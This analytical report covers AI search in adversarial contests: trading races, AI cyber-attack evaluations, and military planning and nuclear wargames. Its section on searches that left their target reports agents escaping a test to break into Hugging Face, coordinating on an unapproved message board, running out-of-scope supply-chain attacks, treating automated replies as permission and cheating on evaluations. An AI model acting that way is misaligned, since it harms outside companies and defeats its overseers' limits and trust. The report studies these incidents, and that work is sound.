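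The cost of training a strong game-playing program can fall quickly. In January 2017, Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat top professionals at two-player poker over 120,000 hands. Its training cost around $100,000, and it ran on 1,200 processor cores. Two years later, their program Pluribus beat professionals at a six-player table after training that cost less than $150, and it ran on 28 cores. Sokota and colleagues estimate that training their Stratego program, Ataraxos, cost less than $8,000, compared with at least $3 million for DeepMind's earlier program, DeepNash. These programs differ in too many ways to measure the return on search, but they do show the cost per unit of strength falling within a few years. Rivals usually learn of such methods at about the same time, because researchers publish them.

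### A race won by microseconds

High-speed trading provides the best measurements of a relative goal outside games. The goal is almost purely relative, because a trading message that arrives second earns nothing, however fast it was. The firms buy speed rather than more candidates, so their race is evidence about the incentive to outdo rivals but provides little evidence about AI search itself.

Suppose the price of a contract on the S&P 500 share index jumps in Chicago. For a moment, some sellers elsewhere still offer funds that track the same index at the old, lower price. The first firm to buy from them makes an almost certain profit at their expense, while the sellers race to cancel their offers. Economists call this latency arbitrage. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the design of exchanges, which treat time as continuous and process orders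 one at a time. Even if every firm saw the news at the same instant and had the same equipment, the exchange would have to put one first.

Ordinary market data leave out failed attempts, so nobody outside an exchange could see the losers of these races. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, used a complete set of messages from the London Stock Exchange, about 2.2 billion over 43 trading days in 2015. They counted a race when at least two participants went after the same shares at the same price at almost the same time, and some succeeded while others failed.

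The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Margins were so small that in about 4% of races the winning message arrived slightly after a rival's and won because of random delays inside the exchange's computers. Races made up about 22% of trading volume in these shares. Six firms accounted for 82% of the wins and 87% of the losses.

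The average race was worth only about £2. Aquilina and colleagues put the yearly total at around £60 million for Britain and $5 billion for share markets worldwide (range $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion). They extrapolated the worldwide figure from nine weeks of British data to very different exchanges, so it is much less certain than the count of races. It also leaves out currencies, bonds and futures.

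The $5 billion is the prize, and Aquilina and colleagues did not measure what firms spend to win it. Their data therefore can't show whether that spending uses up as much of the prize as the contest formula predicts, which is about 83% for six equal rivals. The history of the race does fit the other prediction, that better technology speeds everyone up without ending the contest. Within about a decade, firms went from competing over thousandths of a second to millionths and even billionths. According to *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate*, the arms race did not compete the profits away during this race, and the opportunities seemed to stay roughly constant.

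Other investors pay for the race. A firm that posts a standing offer to buy or sell expects to lose money when a faster firm trades against its old price before it can update it, so it charges everyone a little more. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending latency arbitrage would cut the cost investors pay to trade immediately by 17%. They calculated this from the race data, not by observing an exchange that changed its rules. They also think the sums are too small for households saving for retirement to worry about, though the total matters to large investors.

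Budish and colleagues propose frequent batch auctions as a remedy. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then processes them together at a single price. If two firms see the same news 10 microseconds apart, both orders normally land in the same batch, and the firm that offers the better price gets the shares. The head start would matter only if the news came in the last 10 microseconds of an interval, about one time in 10,000. Rivals would still compete, but on price, which benefits whoever is on the other side of the trade.

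The proposal suggests that pursuing some relative goals is wasteful because of how the contest picks its winner, and that changing the rules can redirect the effort. This requires an exchange or a regulator with the power to change them, and military rivals have no exchange between them. In financial markets, Aquilina and colleagues note that the firms profiting from the race have a strong incentive to keep things as they are.

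### Why a rival might stop

Rivals could also agree to search less. Suppose the two applicants for the flat promise to write only 5 drafts each. Each still wins half the time and now keeps 45 on average instead of 25. But the promise makes cheating more attractive. Against a rival who writes 5 drafts, the tenant's best response is to write about 17, which gives her a 78% chance of winning and an average profit of about 60. The rival who kept the promise makes an average profit of only about 17. The landlord sees one letter from each applicant, and neither applicant can count the other's drafts.

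Rivals can keep an agreement more easily when they are few, meet repeatedly and can see what the others do, because each can punish a cheat in the next round. High-speed trading has few main rivals and they compete hundreds of times a day over a single share, yet they kept racing. This is weak evidence that collusion fails in general, because competition law restricts what trading firms can agree to and each firm has good reason to hide its technology. Collusion can also do harm, as when two companies save money at their customers' expense by agreeing to stop improving their products.

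*Artificial Intelligence in Competition* (2026), written by Andrew Lohn for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), raises a more basic objection, which is that winning an AI race guarantees no economic, social or military benefit. A lead in AI has to produce a specific competitive advantage, and that advantage has to produce profit or victory while an opponent tries to prevent it. Either step can fail. CSET expects AI to be decisive in some uses, but expects bottlenecks outside AI and opponents' countermeasures to keep such cases few. A lead may also be too small or too short-lived to matter much. A winner without a plan for turning its lead into something worthwhile may gain little beyond impressive technology.

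In the contest, this argument concerns V, the value of the prize. Rivals decide how much to spend based on what they believe the prize is worth. If both applicants believe the flat is worth 100 and it turns out to be worth 20, each spends 25 for an average return of 10, and so loses 15 on average. Even if CSET's argument is entirely right about the benefits, it would therefore reduce spending only if rivals came to accept it. Two applicants who both knew the true value would spend 5 each. If only one knew it and the other was committed to spending 25, the one who knew would do best to drop out.

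The argument is also weaker for rivals who fear losing more than they want to win. Spending in the contest depends on the gap in value between winning and losing. A country that gains nothing from having the better weapons planner may still lose territory if its enemy has the better one, and a shop that earns no extra profit from better advertising may lose customers to a competitor that advertises better. If winning is worth 0 and losing is worth −100, the gap is still 100, and each side still spends 25.

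## Attack and defence in software

The letting agency keeps its applicants' bank statements on a server. Security earns the agency nothing extra, but it pays for it because it fears losing customers after a break-in. The intruder pays for search because the statements are worth money. Each adapts to the other, so both face an adversarial target.

Search works better here than in letter-writing because a program can often check whether an attempt succeeded. The tenant needed a friend to guess which draft would move her landlord, but an attacker can see whether a break-in opened the files. The attacker therefore avoids the problem Brown and colleagues found in mathematics, of producing a right answer but failing to identify it. Attempts also cost little to run, and a single flaw may be enough to get in. The agency can run the same checks at the same low cost, but it has to find every flaw that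 an attacker might.

Researchers use automatic checks of this kind to measure AI models. In a capture-the-flag task, a model must exploit a weakness in a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of text. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has tracked such skills since 2023. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete any expert-level tasks before April 2025. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, completed them 73% of the time.

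### A simulated attack in 32 steps

A capture-the-flag task tests one skill, but a real intrusion can require dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network with four sections and about 20 machines, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The model starts with access to the network, and the attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. A second simulation, Cooling Tower, represents an industrial control system.

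AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds results for GPT-5.5 and for a newer version of Mythos Preview. Together, the two sets of tests give these counts of completed attacks:

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | none |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

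With only ten attempts, the gap between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be luck. A model with a true success rate of 45% would succeed in three or fewer attempts about a quarter of the time, and in six or more about as often. The average number of steps completed is more informative because it also counts partial progress. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps and the first Mythos Preview 22. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 had nearly completed the full simulation by July 2026, which made the simulation less useful for comparing the strongest models.

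*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on the two simulations, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Performance rose log-linearly with the computing used during an attempt, so each tenfold increase added roughly the same amount of progress, with no sign of levelling off. In chess, by contrast, each tenfold increase in search added less than the one before. AISI stopped each attempt on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write) and expects that models would have got further with a higher limit.

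An attacker can also try again after failing. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, three attempts give a 66% chance of at least one success, and ten give 97%. But a failed attempt on a real network may alert someone. The simulations had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so the model could retry freely.

### How fast the tasks are getting longer

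AISI also measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete alone 80% of the time. Length here means the time a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, or growing almost threefold a year. In February 2026, it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is almost sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they had begun a new one.

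The evidence for growth is much firmer than the evidence for any particular rate. Leaving out any one earlier model only moves the 4.7-month estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for general software tasks, using results from METR, a research non-profit. But AISI timed experts on just over a third of its own tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so they can't be used to measure its limit.

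AISI also measures the time horizons with a small search budget. It stops each attempt at 2.5 million tokens because, without a cap, the models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. An attacker could pay to use more tokens.

### A network with no planted way in

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from a harder simulation called Zero Energy, the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The simulation took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike The Last Ones, this network has no planted route for an attacker to find.

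SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber security authority, helped review its design. The corporate, management and research systems are separate, and the machines run automatic protection. AISI gave the models the single goal of gaining administrative control of the research systems, with no hints about how to do it.

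Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Luck is a poor explanation for 12 successes in 12 runs, since a model with a true success rate of 75% would do that only about 3% of the time.

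*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. This is guided search, in which each result narrows down what to try next.

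Several conditions made the task easier. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and one built-in Windows protection, and the systems lacked the latest patches. A mistake in the network's setup also gave the models access to internal systems from the start, though without any passwords. The result is therefore stronger evidence about what a model can do once it is partly inside a network than about whether it can get in from outside. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

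The biggest gap is that no security team was defending the network by investigating alerts or cutting off machines during the 15 hours of a typical run. Like KataGo in the Go experiments, Zero Energy was a fixed opponent. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI regards the results as a minimum, because better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could improve them.

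*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation by the security company Irregular, found that the model averaged 100% on challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion, which in security usually means avoiding detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. If this pattern holds more widely, models have improved faster at breaking in than at staying unnoticed, and a network with people watching it would be a much harder target than Zero Energy.

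Irregular concluded that the model could put real systems at meaningful risk, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's own risk framework rates a model Critical if it can develop working zero-day exploits in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Zero-day exploits are attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI delayed Astra after it reached critical hacking abilities in testing. These judgements are hard to compare because "hardened" has no fixed meaning. AISI, for example, uses the word for a network with strong controls and no guards.

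Attackers already use AI outside the laboratory. The Jakarta Post mentions separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. But a list of targets doesn't show how much the AI contributed, and a skilled human may have done most of the work.

### Searching your own code first

The owners of a piece of software can use the same models to look for its flaws, and they have some advantages over an attacker. They can search before anyone else has seen the program, and they have the source code, which outsiders may lack. Each repair also permanently removes a flaw an attacker might have found. In July 2026, AISI described an exercise in which its engineers used frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in its own research platform.

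Suppose the letting agency's software has 20 flaws, any one of which would let an intruder in. The agency searches first, finds each flaw with probability 0.9 and repairs whatever it finds. An attacker then finds each remaining flaw with probability 0.5. For any one flaw, the chance that the agency misses it and the attacker finds it is 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05. The chance that the attacker finds none of the 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, so the attacker has about a 64% chance of getting in, even though the agency repairs nine flaws in ten on average.

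If the agency finds each flaw with probability 0.99, the attacker's chance falls to about 10%. The table gives the attacker's chance of finding at least one flaw in other cases:

| Share of flaws the owner finds first | Attacker finds half of the rest | Attacker finds all of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 64% | 88% |
| 99% | 10% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 2% |

This is the best argument for giving defenders strong search. If the owner finds 99% of the flaws, even a perfect attacker gets in less than one time in five, because there is usually nothing left to find. But the benefit comes late. An owner who improves from 50% to 90% has done a great deal of work and is still likely to suffer a break-in. A larger program also needs a more thorough search. With 200 flaws instead of 20, an owner who finds 99% of them is back to a 63% chance of a break-in.

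The calculation assumes that the agency finds or misses each flaw independently of the others. If its search instead found all 20 flaws nine times in ten and none otherwise, it would still find 90% of them on average, but the attacker would get in only about 10% of the time. Those break-ins would be more serious, because the attacker would have about ten flaws to use, compared with one or two in the original case.

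The calculation also assumes that the flaws the agency misses are no harder for the attacker to find than the others. If both use the same model, they will probably miss many of the same flaws. The coding agents in the BOBA tests, for example, first failed at the same request about eight times as often as chance would predict. If shared blind spots cut the attacker's chance of finding each remaining flaw from 0.5 to 0.05, the risk of a break-in drops from 64% to about 10%. But an attacker with a newer or different model shares fewer blind spots with the agency. The agency therefore has to search again whenever a better model becomes available to its opponents, because its security depends on how its search compares with theirs.

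One flaw isn't always enough for an attacker. An attacker in The Last Ones has to complete 32 steps. If a security team had a 5% chance of noticing each step, and noticing any one let it shut the attacker out immediately, the attacker would complete all 32 only 19% of the time. But that defence requires people or programs that watch the network and respond before the attack is over, which AISI's simulations left out.

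### Finding a flaw and fixing it

So far the example has assumed that the agency repairs every flaw as soon as it finds it. Suppose instead that it finds 99% of the flaws but repairs only 90% of those before the attacker arrives. Each flaw then has about an 11% chance of still being open, and the attacker gets in 67% of the time. That is slightly worse than if the agency had found only 90% of the flaws and repaired them all immediately. Beyond some point, therefore, the agency would gain more from faster repairs than from more search.

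AI search speeds up finding software flaws much more than it speeds up the work that follows. Somebody has to confirm that a reported flaw is real, write a repair that doesn't break anything else and get customers to install it. In October 2025, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned that AI might reveal more flaws than organisations can deal with. According to The Independent's *AI will 'pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit'*, he expects the situation to improve eventually, but the transition to be painful for those who cannot use AI well in their defence.

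Attackers are also getting faster. City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK's national infrastructure* reported that the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack had fallen to days by May 2025, and that the NCSC expected AI could cut it to hours. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised organisations to deal with flaws within hours and to disconnect old systems they can't patch.

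AI companies can give defenders a head start by letting them use a strong model first. In August 2026, OpenAI offered vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions on security work, and expanded Daybreak, its programme for giving defenders access to such models. The head start lasts only until attackers can get a comparable model, most likely an open-weight one, because anyone can download those and remove their safeguards. AISI found that a recent open-weight model trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months on its cyber tests, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

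Restrictions can also hinder defenders. Axios reported that the leading models, which cannot easily distinguish a security team from an intruder, often refused requests from many of them. In July 2026, intruders broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. When the company tried to analyse the attack with American models, it ran into their guardrails, so it instead used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

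### Searches that left their target

AI agents escaped from one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's August 2026 report, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

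METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, published the same month, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. In July, The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* had described the attack as an attempt to get the solution to a test, but METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's scorer worked. On either account, they attacked an outside company because doing so seemed useful for their score. This is third-party harm, meaning damage to people who are neither the searcher nor the opponent.

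The incident proves that an agent can go beyond its assigned target and break into a real company without being told to. It doesn't show whether agents built differently would have done the same. It also doesn't show how often this happens, because a single case gives no count of the tests that stayed within bounds.

AISI had an incident of its own later that month. In its technical paper, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, AISI reports 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges. Some of these actions targeted real people and organisations. None succeeded, and AISI knows of no harm. The instructions may have been part of the cause. AISI had switched on internet access so that the agents could download tools but, as OpenAI points out, had not told them explicitly how they could and could not use it.

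AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes its next tests, in which language models simulated everything the agent encountered so that outsiders were not in danger. The agent's only assignment was to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. AISI watched for supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that a target relies on and so can affect everyone else who uses it. GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack on an out-of-scope target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

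AISI rewrote the instructions to make clear that only the listed local systems were in scope, but GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

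AISI measured the 29.2% rate in scenarios chosen to resemble earlier incidents, with OpenAI's safeguards against such attacks switched off, so it is not a rate for ordinary use. The model may also have detected signs of the simulation and behaved differently as a result, which AISI considers the main limitation of the tests. AISI thinks the model might attempt the same attacks outside a simulation.

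However, OpenAI reports that in its own tests GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings can be true if the newer model breaks fewer rules in general but is more willing, or more able, to carry out this kind of attack. The percentages do not separate skill from willingness to leave the target, because a completed attack requires both.

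Earlier results also suggest that stronger models do not necessarily break the rules more often. In July 2026, AISI measured how often five models took prohibited actions or other shortcuts in its cyber tests. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, the oldest of the three OpenAI models. The Decoder reports that AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating, and that training details made a substantial difference.

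## Military planning and weapons

Armed forces search for plans and weapons as well as ways into computer networks. Staff officers compare courses of action, which are outline plans for reaching an objective, such as different ways to strike an airfield. They decide how to divide aircraft, troops and missiles among places that all need them, and they invent deceptions, such as a dummy camp that draws fire away from the real one. Engineers look for a missile design that gets past the enemy's jamming, while the enemy's engineers look for a jammer that stops it. These searches are all adversarial because the enemy will adapt to make the plan or weapon fail.

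Suppose two generals each divide six battalions among three valleys, and whoever sends more battalions to a valley takes it. Each general has 28 ways to divide them. An even split of 2, 2 and 2 loses to 3, 3 and 0, which takes two valleys. But 3, 3 and 0 loses to 4, 1 and 1, which loses to 0, 3 and 3. A general who knows the other's division and has time to respond can always take two valleys. Game theorists call this a Colonel Blotto game.

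Surprise matters in this game because the enemy can beat any division of battalions it has seen. Speed also matters because the general who works out a reply sooner can move last. With 20 battalions and ten valleys, there are about ten million possible divisions, too many for a staff to compare without a computer. If one general takes 16 minutes to answer each change and the other takes eight seconds, the faster one will nearly always have the last move. But battalions take hours to march, so fast planning helps most with fast forces such as missiles, drones and malicious software.

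If a plan depends on surprise, the searcher can't test it on the enemy beforehand. Its score has to come from a simulation or an expert's opinion, and either can be wrong.

### What the Pentagon wants

The US defence department now calls itself the Department of War. In *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memorandum issued on 9 January (Department of War, 2026), Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He wants the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release, and sets up a board that meets monthly and can waive internal rules that slow projects down. He writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

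Several of Hegseth's seven priority projects involve search. Agent Network will develop AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. Ender's Foundry will build faster simulations, and Open Arsenal aims to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Hegseth wants updates to reach troops faster than the enemy can adapt, so any fixed pace can become too slow if the enemy speeds up. The memorandum is good evidence of what the department wants, but it contains orders and deadlines rather than results.

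A dispute with Anthropic suggests how hard the department would find it to give up a strong model. The Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, which relays a New York Times report, describes how Anthropic refused to supply the military without assurances that its products would not be used for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon found these limits unacceptable. In mid-July 2026, the Air Force told major contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by 1 September. About a month later, it told them they did not have to do so immediately.

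The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles American electronic spying and code-breaking, kept testing Claude Mythos. It used the model to look for weaknesses in US military networks and in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A senior official who had recently left the government compared stopping this work completely to "unilateral disarmament".

The comparison shows how at least one official saw the incentive, but that official was anonymous and the model's military value was uncertain. The New York Times reported that tests were still under way of whether Mythos could break into highly protected foreign networks. As in the contest for the flat, a rival's spending depends on what it believes the prize is worth.

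### When preparation looks like a threat

An official in Beijing who learned of the NSA's tests could not easily tell whether the agency was preparing to defend itself or to attack, because the same model can find flaws in American networks for engineers to repair or in Chinese networks for hackers to use. China might respond by expanding its own search for flaws, which would alarm the Americans. This is the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe.

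The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the strength of the security dilemma depends on whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones and whether attack or defence has the advantage, as *Coercive Cooperation*, an essay by the engineer Eric Drexler, summarises it. The dilemma is worst when weapons look alike and attack has the advantage.

AI search for attack is hard to distinguish from AI search for defence. A coastal gun is visibly defensive because it points out to sea, but a data centre looks the same from outside whether it is being used to plan an invasion or a defence against one. The two jobs also overlap, because military staff testing their defences have to look for the best attack on them. There is no general answer to whether AI search favours attack or defence. In software, for example, the advantage depends on whether owners find and repair flaws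 before attackers use them.

### Plans in eight seconds

The US Air Force has compared machine-written plans with human ones in a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the second trial, in July 2025, teams from six companies and one from the military had two weeks to build software that matched targets with aircraft and weapons. Human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

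The quality of these plans is less clear. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reported that the software was about as accurate as humans. But a general on the programme told Breaking Defense that some of the plans would not have worked because of subtle errors, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Both accounts can be true, because human plans contain errors too.

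In an hour, two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems, or some 300 per problem. An officer who spent one minute checking each solution would need more than 100 hours to review one company's output. Officers will therefore see only a shortlist, and much of the choice will depend on how software ranks the solutions.

The AI tools outperformed human planners more clearly in the third trial. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force account, that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the human planners' plans. The AI tools took less than a minute, while the humans took about 19 minutes.

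Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trial, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). He had deliberately stressed the human planners and given them unfamiliar problems involving land, sea, space and electronic warfare. Both sides worked with unclassified stand-ins for real weapons data, and the company with the best tool had reworked all the briefing material so that its software could read it. Producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out, and none of the tools was ready for operational use.

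The 97% figure also measures performance against a fixed goal. A plan can be viable and tactically valid and still lose to an enemy who anticipates it, as the even split of battalions does. The DASH figures are therefore good evidence that machines can quickly produce acceptable plans under favourable conditions, but weak evidence that those plans would defeat an enemy.

### Language models in nuclear wargames

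In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the opposing leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 wargames. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and announced what they intended to do. Each then chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to full nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice. The action could differ from the announcement.

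At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side went as far as threatening strategic strikes, which use larger weapons against the enemy's homeland. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level:

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic nuclear threat | Full nuclear war |
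|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column represents three cases of full nuclear war. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because of a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's action with a more extreme one. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing. Threats rarely worked, and opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after a nuclear-level action.

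The rules partly explain this. The side that acted more forcefully in a turn gained territory in proportion to how much more forceful its action was, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. Nuclear attacks also destroyed forces, but none of the conditions for ending the game depended on civilian deaths. A player searching for the best move under these rules had a strong reason to escalate one step further than its opponent.

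GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in all of its games with a time limit, where holding back could mean certain defeat. Payne notes that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently.

The closest thing to a replication had a different result. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a border crisis between two nuclear powers and let the AI players set their own aims. The players avoided war, even when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

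League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from a game's goals rather than from the models. They ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their own moves instead of picking from a list. Either the goals or the free-form moves could therefore explain why their result differs from Payne's. They propose running a single scenario a few hundred times with one model, varying the goals and the form of the moves separately.

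Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, offer another explanation. Language models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve far more than accepting defeat or ending a war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and their private doubts rarely appear in the training texts. Panda and Reddie add that games between models provide evidence about models but little about how human leaders would act.

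A much larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found far less nuclear use than Payne did. It collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy. In crises, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, and chose to use them in less than 2%. The questions had no opponent who replied, score or sequence of turns, so the difference from Payne's results is more evidence that the setting affects what models choose.

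The answers were also unstable. Each model answered every question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions. On 24%, the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. On average, models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that this difference need not be bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. They collected no human answers for comparison.

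*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models on one decision at the end of a fixed crisis, where launching was always the best move under the rules. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine took part when the question was presented as a move in an academic game. A refusal in a chat window is therefore weak evidence that the same model would refuse inside planning software.

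These rates are all for single answers, but a planning staff would ask for many, so even a rare recommendation would have more chances to appear. Whether such a plan reaches a commander depends on how the plans are scored. If the score counts only territory, the rarest and most violent plan could rank first.

### How it could go wrong

One fear is that a crisis could escalate faster than leaders can follow. Two planning systems could respond to each other's moves within seconds, and leaders on each side might feel they had no time to question their own system's advice. The DASH trials support the concern about speed. The wargames show that escalation is possible under some rules, but they gave models full command of their forces, which models do not have in reality. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

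The best objection to this scenario is that humans remain in command, but this protects against less than it seems to. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne says that nobody is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos, but that human strategists already get advice from models. A leader with ten minutes to choose from a list of five plans makes the final choice but has little control over what is on the list. Human command protects better when a decision can wait, because staff then have time to look for plans the software left out.

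Search could also make striking first more attractive. Suppose a country expects to lose 100 if its enemy strikes first, 20 if it strikes first itself, and nothing if neither side strikes. If it thinks the enemy will strike with probability p, its expected loss from waiting is 100p, so striking looks better once p is above 20%. Now suppose a search finds a better opening attack, which cuts the loss from striking first from 20 to 5. Striking then looks better once p is above 5%. The enemy can make the same calculation and see that the country would now strike on weaker suspicion, which gives the enemy more reason to strike.

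This argument is much weaker for nuclear war. Several nuclear powers keep missiles on submarines so that they can retaliate even after losing everything on land, which keeps striking first very dangerous. Neither the DASH trials nor the wargames tested whether AI search could find those submarines. A first-strike advantage is more plausible against satellites, air defences or computer networks, which an attacker might disable before the other side responds.

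Scarce data make a reliable first strike harder to plan. No two countries have fought a nuclear war, and an enemy hides the most useful information about its forces most carefully. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* reports that officers and industry experts stressed how much data and human support military AI needs. A planner can generate more data in a simulator, but the search may then exploit the simulator's mistakes, much as Ataraxos played worse when its search could exploit quirks in its own network. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, the AI playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever the state of the game, apparently repeating history rather than planning.

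This is a good reason to doubt that search will soon find a war-winning plan, but a much weaker reason to feel safe, because a leader who trusts a faulty simulator may start a war over a plan that works only in the simulator. In the sum above, the country attacks because of its estimate of what it would lose by striking first, whether or not that estimate is right.

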